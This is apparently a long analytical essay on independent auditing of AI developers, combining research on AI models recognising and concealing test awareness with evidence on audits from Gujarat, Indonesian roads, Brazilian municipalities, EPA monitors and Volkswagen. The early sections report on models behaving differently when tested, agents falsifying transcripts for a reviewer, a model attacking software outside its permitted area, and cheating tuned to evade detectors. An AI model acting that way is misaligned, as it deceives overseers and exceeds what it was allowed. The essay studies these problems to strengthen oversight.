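Comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, can help explain why a model mentions being tested less often. Heidari and colleagues tested versions of Olmo3, an open model family, from several stages of training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs with any sign of stated test awareness rose from 0.9% before the later stages of training to 6.1% at the end. An internal signal that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones was already present before those later stages, strengthened during the first of them and then stayed stable. If such a signal held steady while statements about testing declined, that would suggest the model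 still recognised tests but had stopped mentioning them. OpenAI reports that in some of its test suites, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated reasoning about grading and monitoring fell significantly during training, and an outside auditor could compare checkpoints to investigate why.

Reading activations is more speculative. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. Apollo also argues that activations are harder to suppress through training than words are. That may be true, but methods for interpreting activations are not yet dependable.

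Donnelly and colleagues built a test of those methods. A researcher normally can't check a claim about unstated awareness, because nobody knows what the model recognised. They therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning testing in its reasoning. They could then check the methods' results against the symbol. When told in its instructions that the interaction was not a test, the model added the symbol to under 1% of its answers on every benchmark in the comparison.

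The researchers then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best versions from the three families had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best performer from many candidates. But they had fitted the methods to the original model, which may have lowered the scores on the retrained one.

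The answer key is also flawed, because the symbol seems to track whether a prompt looks like an exam question better than whether somebody is testing the model's intentions, and alignment auditors care more about tests of intentions. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, but on only 5% of those from HarmBench, which asks for dangerous help.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six open models. Their internal signal separated test prompts from real conversations reasonably well in every model, but it barely predicted which individual outputs would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, about what a random signal would give. The signal may partly reflect differences in wording between benchmark questions and chat messages.

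Researchers can also change a model's activations through steering, which strengthens or weakens an internal signal while the model runs. Anthropic used it to suppress signals related to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Auditors can learn from such experiments without having to decide which runs the model recognised as tests. But strong steering can damage a model, so they have to check that the misbehaviour isn't a side effect. Heidari and colleagues, for example, got empty responses from one of the models they steered.

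Apollo claims that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and materially affects results, which is more than the mixed evidence supports. Apollo also stands to benefit, because it conducts such evaluations and would receive the access. Its case for parity is harder to dismiss. If Larch has already built a steering tool and used it in its own safety tests, it can hardly argue that the tool is useless to outsiders. Its security concerns would then apply mainly to where and how outsiders use the tool.

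### Comparing tests with real use

Records of real use avoid much of the problem because they show what the model did when nobody was testing it, but they exist only after the model is in use. OpenAI tries to get similar evidence earlier through what it calls deployment simulation. It takes past conversations, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement, which software then checks for bad behaviour. To measure the method's accuracy, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's deployment and compared the results with the model's record in real use. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

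OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff for Astra. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the cases where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, though those records came from a mixture of models. When an AI judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

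Some of the fall in flags could also be due to a loss of evidence, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's. An outside auditor could check this by judging the same tasks from the models' actions alone, but would need OpenAI's records of internal use. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers internal use only for agreed models and periods.

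### Can an audit deter a model?

Deterrence works only on someone who expects to be caught, cares about the consequences and can change their behavior. Larch's managers fit that description, but it is much less clear that a model does. The model's weights don't change when an auditor publishes a report, so the finding affects the model only if Larch responds by changing its instructions, adding monitoring or retraining it.

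Instructions can have a large effect. When AISI stated more explicitly that internet access was out of bounds, Astra's attacks on outside software fell from 60 of 499 samples to 2 of 500. AISI had clarified a rule without threatening an inspection, so the drop only resembles deterrence. Expecting an inspection had a more mixed effect on the agents in the Hugging Face incident, some of which falsified their transcripts for a reviewer that didn't exist.

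Retraining can have equally striking effects. After that incident, OpenAI built a test that combines very hard hacking tasks with a honeypot, a tempting target planted outside the permitted area. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it penalises cheating across its training tasks but did not train Astra on honeypots built for this test, so the result suggests that what Astra learned in training carried over to a new situation. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks in one test doesn't show that Astra would stay within every boundary in real use.

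Training acts on the behaviour that the developer detects. Suppose an auditor runs Larch's model on 100 bugs. The model cheats on 20 of them, and the auditor's detector catches 14 of those cheats. Larch then penalises the kinds of cheating that were caught, and at the next audit the detector catches none. The second audit would give this result whether the model had stopped cheating altogether or had stopped only the kinds that the detector recognises, leaving the other six cheats in place.

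METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly overt. It credited this partly to OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. But avoiding such training may not be enough, because Astra's control over its own reasoning increased during training even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

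Published audits could also affect later models by entering their training data. Donnelly and colleagues cite research in which models that had learned how evaluations work scored as safer, even when they didn't mention being tested. A detailed report on Larch's tests might therefore improve the next model's results more than its behavior.

An auditor can guard against some of this by withholding a second detection method and some new tasks from the developer. If the first detector finds nothing at the next audit but the second still finds cheating, the training probably taught the model to avoid the first. The auditor would also need Larch's training records, because a clean result means less if Larch trained the model against the detector that produced it.

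## Do auditors report truthfully when the audited company pays them?

An auditor with a second detector, unseen tasks and full training records could still publish a misleading report. If Larch chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire it next year, the auditor has a reason to overlook the six crashed tasks. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India, where researchers compared auditors' pollution readings with independent measurements.

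### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the ordinary system, in which each plant hired a private audit firm and paid it directly. The firm visited in three seasons of the year, sampled the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

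The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify an auditor that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. So many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

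Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010. These plants had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a "backcheck" but not which readings would be repeated.

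In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' accuracy between the two groups.

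| Measure | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and backchecks, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | About 0.09 too low |

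Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the backchecks found that 59% did. The invented readings clustered just below the limit, presumably because a plant that narrowly complies attracts less attention than one with very low readings.

Auditors must have been responsible for most of the false readings in the ordinary system. Plants knew when auditors were coming but not when backcheckers were, so some may have cleaned up for the day of the audit, which would make an honest auditor's readings look false. But plants under the new system also knew the audit dates, and there the gap between auditors' and backcheckers' readings was much smaller.

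In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and the new rules. Across the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had not submitted audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports the reduction as 28%.

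Nearly all of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely high readings in the ordinary group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

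### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy bonuses, because plants under the new rules got all four. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each one separately.

They also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still benefit an auditor who faced backchecks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would still be tempted to skip it.

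There is some evidence about the separate effects of the new rules. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the ordinary rules. The timing suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise them, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that after a backcheck at one client, audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary rules, possibly because they started to expect checks there too.

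The ordinary system already included two popular remedies, certification and a cap on how long a firm could audit the same plant, but auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Those rules may have prevented worse misreporting, but they were clearly not enough while the regulator rarely checked the reports.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor any say in who audits whom. According to J-PAL, plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price. A company can therefore pay for an audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee. J-PAL doesn't report how often auditors have filed false readings since the change, so it is unclear how well the statewide version works. The experiment itself lasted two years, which may have been too short for auditors and backcheckers to learn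 to collude.

### Accounts, credit ratings and reputation

Companies also usually choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts and rate their debt. Evidence from these fields is less direct because researchers rarely have anything like a backcheck. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write that they knew of no earlier study in any field with an independent measure of auditors' accuracy at the time of reporting.

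The main Gujarat study cites two papers on credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that both judged the same kind of complex debt. The surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods alone wouldn't readily explain that pattern.

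The best-known failure in financial auditing involved fees for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was auditing, and ignored signs of fraud. The case shows that an auditor may have more to lose than the audit fee, though one scandal can't show how common the problem is. Auditors in Gujarat also sold consulting, and plants under the ordinary system that hired a consultant paid about 34,000 rupees on average for the consulting, more than they paid for an audit.

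The United States responded to its accounting scandals by supervising auditors more closely. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited. It also put auditors of public companies under an oversight board, the PCAOB, which decides who may perform these audits and investigates and fines auditors. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the American securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left this requirement out of the Act.

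This kind of supervision might work even when the client pays, if auditors expect someone to check their work. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. That study and the Gujarat backchecks support monitoring people who are trusted to act honestly, but neither shows how much the PCAOB has achieved.

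The strongest argument that client payment can work is that auditors can profit from a reputation for accuracy, because a clean report from an auditor with that reputation means more. Gujarat's ordinary system provides some evidence of this. Among 17 audit firms whose accuracy Duflo and colleagues could measure, the worst understated pollution by about 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were roughly accurate. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be chance. The more accurate firm's clients also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties.

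Cleaner plants may have hired accurate auditors to set themselves apart from dirty ones. Larch could likewise hire the strictest evaluator it could find if its 71% were sound, but this only works if readers know which evaluators are strict. The head of Gujarat's regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good, whereas few readers of an AI evaluation could judge whether the evaluator had been thorough. Dirty plants could also hire lenient auditors, so reputation sustained a few honest firms without making the rest of the market honest.

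An auditor's reputation for accuracy may have protected some plants that didn't deserve it. Clients of accurate auditors received fewer penalties even when Duflo and colleagues controlled for the pollution the regulator had measured at those plants before the experiment.

### Who pays the AI evaluators

METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR was not paid for its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Transluce's OpenAI pilot is also unpaid. Public accounts of Apollo's four-month assessment don't make clear who is paying.

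Faculty's position is closer to that of a Gujarat auditor under the ordinary system, because Anthropic chose the firm and pays for its work directly. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, also announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, and the two run a joint business group. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the purpose of that relationship as promoting the use of Anthropic's tools by businesses. When NPR asked about the arrangement, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't address the potential conflict of interest.

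Accenture could lose money if Faculty published something that discouraged businesses from using Anthropic's models. Nothing suggests that Accenture has pressured Faculty. But a reader of a favourable report can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing wrong or was unusually forgiving, which is what people hire an outside evaluator to settle.

According to AFP, the open letter that evaluators published in September says that embedded evaluators shouldn't belong to frontier AI companies or answer to them, have "other significant commercial business with them", or accept any reward that depends on their findings. Accenture's joint business group seems to breach the condition on other business, unless Accenture considers the group insignificant.

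The letter, as AFP reports it, doesn't rule out payment by the developer. A flat fee for a single assessment would satisfy the third condition. But if Larch pays a flat fee and can choose a different evaluator next year, the second year's fee may depend on the first year's findings, even though no contract links the two. In Gujarat, auditors' hope of repeat business was one of the main reasons they were lenient.

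Evaluators that refuse money can depend on developers in other ways. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products that would otherwise be costly to run "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". A donor could pay for the computing but couldn't give METR access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. SecureBio had agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

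Personal ties are harder to document. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such links alone are weak evidence of bias, since the field is small and people who can evaluate frontier models often know those who build them. Evaluators' own financial interests are a more concrete problem. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who used to work for developers may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

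Developers have mainly seen staff movement as a threat to their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports a possible ban on evaluators working inside two companies at once. The ban would not stop an evaluator from going easy on Anthropic in March and joining its staff in June, and it could make evaluators more dependent on a single company.

### The case for letting developers pay

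Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent. The urgency partly justifies this, because no large enough fund exists yet and an evaluation that waits for one may come after the model's release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs "a viable business model". Donations have provided some of the funding, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators.

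Developers have far more money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their joint effort. It also seems fair for the companies that profit from risky models, rather than taxpayers or charities, to pay for checking them.

Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which could reveal failures that a research group would miss. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement isn't exclusive and that Accenture will work with other developers too. A large firm with many clients should be less afraid of losing one than a small evaluator would be. But Arthur Andersen was also large, and its consulting work meant it had more to lose if a single client left.

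These arguments support making developers pay for evaluations and letting evaluators build up knowledge of a company over several years. They give much weaker support for letting the developer choose the evaluator, since Larch could pay the same amount into a fund that someone else controlled.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it discourages | What a developer could still do | Used in Gujarat's experiment? |
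|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Pleasing a client to keep the fee | Limit access for an evaluator it dislikes | New system only |
| Assignment by a third party | Competing for work by being lenient | Offer side payments or later jobs | New system only |
| Repeat checks | Careless or false reporting | Show both evaluators the same incomplete records | New system only |
| Licensing | Reports bad enough to cost a licence | Choose the most lenient licensed firm | Both systems |
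| Cooling-off periods | Softening a report to get a job | Control fees and access | Neither |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum standards for evaluators, and move them to another company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding.

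As long as contributions are voluntary, developers could threaten to stop paying a fund whose evaluators embarrassed them. The threat would be weaker than it is now, because one company's withdrawal wouldn't ruin the fund. Access is the harder problem, because an AI fund without legal backing could pay METR to examine Larch but couldn't make Larch let METR in. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, could order plants to admit auditors they hadn't chosen.

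Assignment would also have to allow for the security screening that developers such as OpenAI already carry out. If Larch could veto any evaluator without explanation, it would soon regain influence over the choice. A third party could assign the evaluator and let Larch object only on stated grounds, such as the evaluator having a job offer from a rival. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because only a handful of organisations can do this work and they specialise in different things, so a group that tests biological risks can't simply replace one that studies deception.

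Brundage and colleagues propose licensing auditors through an accreditation scheme and creating an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. They also want standard terms that stop developers shopping for favourable auditors. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits but would also have to follow these rules. In Gujarat, the threat of decertification didn't stop auditors from inventing readings, which suggests that such a body would have to inspect actual audits and be willing to revoke licences.

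Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. Long periods would make it hard to hire the few people with the right experience, since many of them have worked for a developer. Barring people only from evaluating a former employer would restrict hiring less than barring them from all evaluations. Disclosing shares, or requiring staff to give them up, would address existing financial interests. The EU's rule on experts' recent contracts with developers is less strict, since such contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone.

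Repeat checks may be the easiest remedy to try first, because they don't require changing who pays the evaluator. Suppose each of the first evaluator's tests had a 20% chance of being re-examined by a second evaluator. The chance of re-examining at least one misreported test would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ, where *n* is the number of misreported tests. That is 20% for one test, 67% for five and 89% for ten. An evaluator that regularly misreported results would probably have at least one of those tests re-examined, but a single test misreported to favour a client would usually go unchecked.

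Checking transcripts should in some ways be easier than checking pollution, because two evaluators can read the same transcript, whereas a plant's emissions can change between visits. If the first evaluator reported no leaked answers in Larch's runs and the second found eleven, the first would have to explain the discrepancy. However, the second evaluator would need the same access as the first, and developers already worry about how many outsiders see their records.

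Paying for accuracy would be riskier. In Gujarat, the backchecks measured quantities such as particulates with the same equipment and procedures that auditors used. A count of leaked answers could be checked in a fairly similar way, but a judgment that Larch's safeguards are adequate couldn't. If evaluators earned more for matching a second opinion, they might report what they expected the other evaluator to say. Two evaluators that relied on the same AI reviewer could also agree because they shared its mistakes, and both would collect the bonus.

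## Does inspection reduce misconduct, or only hide it?

Suppose Larch's auditors are honest, and Larch neither chooses nor pays them. Whether the prospect of an audit changes how Larch runs its tests still depends on what Larch stands to gain and lose.

### When gaming pays

Let g be what Larch gains from an inflated score if nobody detects it, and L what it loses if somebody does. An audit happens with probability p and finds the gaming with probability d, so the chance that Larch gets caught is pd. Compared with publishing an honest score, gaming earns Larch on average

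(1 − pd)g − pdL

This is positive whenever pd is below g/(g + L).

If g is 1 and L is 4, Larch will game unless it has at least a 20% chance of getting caught. An auditor who finds half of the gaming in the cases they audit (d = 0.5) has to audit at least 40% of cases. An auditor who finds 80% has to audit only 25%.

A developer's right to redact an evaluator's report reduces L. If Larch can remove the most damaging details, so that L falls to 1, the threshold rises to 50%. An auditor who finds half of the gaming in the cases it examines would then have to examine every case just to reach that threshold. If L fell any further, Larch would expect to gain from gaming even if it knew an audit was coming.

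Deterrence depends on what Larch's managers believe p and d to be, which may differ from the real values. The threat of an audit also can't deter a mistake, because nobody weighs g against L before making one. For example, a bug in the harness could be leaking answers without anyone at Larch knowing.

The model also treats d as fixed, though Larch may be able to lower it. Suppose Larch can move its embarrassing runs to a system the auditors don't know about, and that this cuts d from 0.5 to 0.2 but reduces Larch's payoff by 0.2. When p is only 0.1, Larch earns more on average by gaming openly (0.75) than by hiding it (0.70). If p rises to 0.5, Larch loses 0.25 by gaming openly but still earns 0.30 by hiding it. Larch would therefore keep gaming and start hiding it. The share of audits that found gaming would fall from 50% to 20%, which would look like successful deterrence even though Larch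 was still gaming every time.

### Why higher penalties may not help

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued against treating the chance of inspection as a fixed number, like the chance of rain, because inspectors also act on what they expect others to do. For example, police who believe that nobody is speeding have little reason to patrol.

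Suppose each audit costs the auditor 1 and catching a cheat is worth 10 to it. With d at 0.5, an audit is worth its cost only if Larch games more than 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. If Larch games less than that, the auditor stops auditing, and Larch has a reason to start gaming again. If the auditor always audits, Larch stops gaming and the audits waste money. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. With L at 4, Larch games 20% of the time there and the auditor inspects 40% of cases.

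If the penalty L rises from 4 to 9, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to deter Larch, so the auditor can halve its inspections to 20% of cases. Larch still games 20% of the time, because L doesn't appear in the auditor's calculation. Cutting the cost of an audit from 1 to 0.5, however, would lower the rate of gaming to 10%.

The result changes if the auditor can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose a law requires the auditor to inspect 45% of cases, chosen by lot. With L at 4, Larch faces a 22.5% chance of getting caught and stays honest. With L at 9, inspecting 25% of cases would be enough, so the higher penalty now makes deterrence cheaper. The commitment is difficult to keep because once everyone is honest, audits find nothing, and whoever pays for them will be tempted to cut the budget. A statute or a public lottery makes the commitment harder to abandon.

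Illinois's yearly audit is a commitment of this kind, although a narrow one. The European Commission can decide case by case whether to test a model, so it is closer to Tsebelis's police. When evaluators enter a company by invitation, the company decides whether p is above zero.

### Road audits in Indonesia

Some of the best evidence that audits can deter misconduct comes from village road projects in Java. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel, using grants that averaged about $8,900. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages had received their grants but before building started, he told 283 of them, chosen at random, that they would certainly be audited. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

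Once the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug ten small holes in each one to estimate how much material was in it. The team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Villagers did not know about the survey until the engineers arrived. Some material disappears even in honest construction, so Olken built four short test roads to measure normal losses. He measured missing money as the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the engineers estimated it had spent.

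In villages with the ordinary audit risk, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. In one version of the analysis, which compares villages only within the groups used for the random draw, the drop was 4.8 percentage points, small enough that it could be chance. With culverts, retaining walls and similar work included, the drop was about 9 points in every version.

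The threat of an audit seems to explain most of the drop in missing spending. Auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, but they did the main round of audits after the engineers had finished measuring. Missing spending fell about as much in villages that auditors had not yet visited as in those they had, so the auditors' corrections can't explain the drop.

About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or an irregular tender, which doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. In the model, p was 1, but d and L were still low. Elections appear to have raised L. In villages where the head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6%.

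Some of the misconduct may also have shifted to hiring for the project, which the auditors didn't check. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of the project's head became 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households in the survey had a member who did paid work on the road. Officials may have replaced theft with favours, or they may have wanted workers they could trust. Olken considers the first explanation more likely but not proven.

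He also tested public scrutiny by having hundreds of invitations handed out to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the invitations had no clear effect on missing spending overall. They reduced the amount missing from wages but not from materials, probably because workers had a personal reason to defend their wages and nobody had a similar reason to check the materials. If Larch published all its transcripts, outsiders might likewise examine only the results that affected them.

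### Audits by lottery in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two checking accounts, inspecting construction projects and verifying that services exist. The audit agency publishes its report online and sends it to prosecutors and the police.

Because the lottery sometimes picks the same municipality again, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could fairly compare previously audited municipalities with others undergoing their first audit in the same round. Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. There was no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, which fits the idea that audits deter deliberate wrongdoing rather than mistakes.

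Both groups had the same chance of being drawn in future, so Avis and colleagues think the earlier audit changed what mayors believed about the risk. The number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year, so a mayor couldn't easily work out the odds. Mayors also seem to have learned from audits of their neighbours. Each additional audited neighbouring municipality was associated with 7.5% less corruption where there was a local AM radio station, and 10.4% less where there was local television. Where there were no local media, neighbours' audits had no detectable effect.

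Mayors had reason to fear legal trouble, because an audit increased the chance of a later police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20%, though from a low base. Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model to separate the effect of this fear from the effects of elections, and attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to the fear. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but simpler comparisons in the same study support a similar conclusion.

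The main weakness of the study by Avis and colleagues is that it measures corruption by what auditors found, so a mayor who had learned to hide corruption would look like one who had stopped. The researchers checked for signs of hiding. The mix of embezzlement, procurement fraud and inflated invoices didn't change after an audit, and municipalities didn't move spending towards areas less prone to corruption. Auditors also didn't find less corruption when they returned to the same areas of spending. These checks make hiding less likely, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule it out. The evidence from Indonesia is stronger because engineers measured the roads independently of the auditors.

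Avis and colleagues also describe two related studies. In one, Brazil's audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. The share of purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In the other, audit reports released just before elections in Puerto Rico reduced corruption, but the effect faded in later rounds. Unlike Brazilian mayors, politicians there could anticipate the audits.

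### Cleaner air on monitored days

Inspection can also improve conduct only while somebody is looking. US law requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below set limits, and those that fail face costly restrictions on local industry. To save money, many monitoring sites took readings only one day in six, on a schedule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a year ahead.

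*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the other five days. The air around these sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The difference was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost zero when they had been good. It disappeared when a monitor closed, and didn't appear around sites that took readings every day. Weather can't easily explain this, because it doesn't follow a six-day cycle.

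Local governments may have contributed to the difference. They issue public warnings on high-pollution days, asking residents to pollute less, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The air really was cleaner on monitored days, but the readings were misleading because regulators used them to judge the other days too.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) supports the general pattern, but not every detail. Using data from 2014 to 2020, it found about 9% more pollution on days when monitoring sites on a one-day-in-three schedule were switched off, but its result for the one-in-six schedule was inconclusive. Of 423 sites that didn't run daily, 151 had significantly worse air on their days off and 17 had significantly better air. The analysis was fairly simple and didn't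 exclude wildfires, and it doesn't show that anyone at a particular site was cheating.

The EPA replied that its own analyses didn't support these findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the inspectors. It nevertheless stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024.

Hiding the calendar removes only one opportunity for gaming. The EPA Office of Inspector General also found about 4% more pollution when monitors meant to run every day were off. Local agencies could produce such a pattern by scheduling maintenance for days when they expect bad air, though the inspectors found no proof of this. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a statistical test for such well-timed shutdowns. In Texas, the state gave a company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions. Larch would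 have a similar advantage if it could watch an evaluator's session live.

If a power plant reports too little data on its sulphur dioxide emissions, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest of the plant's recent readings, according to an interview published by Resources. Plants therefore gain nothing by switching off a monitor when emissions are high, and few readings are missing. An auditor could similarly count each of Larch's missing runs as a failure, or as a success if the test measured a dangerous ability.

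### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test, so the company didn't need to know in advance when one would take place. Official tests put a car on rollers in a laboratory and take it through a fixed sequence of speeds. The company's software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on. It turned them down in normal driving.

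Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by using portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads for the Volkswagens' results. Volkswagen admitted to American regulators in September 2015 that it had installed the software.

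Volkswagen's penalties eventually ran to tens of billions of dollars, but the threat of them hadn't deterred the company, presumably because its managers thought the chance of detection was close to zero. More tests of the same kind would have made no difference. AI models that recognise tests raise a similar problem, but a model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to do so.

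### Hospitals with inspectors in the building

Hospitals often measure hand washing by sending someone to watch. Srigley and colleagues (2014) compared this method with electronic records of how often staff at a Canadian hospital used soap and sanitiser dispensers. Staff used hallway dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. The increase began after the auditor arrived and occurred only where staff could see them. The official figures therefore measured how staff washed their hands in front of an auditor.

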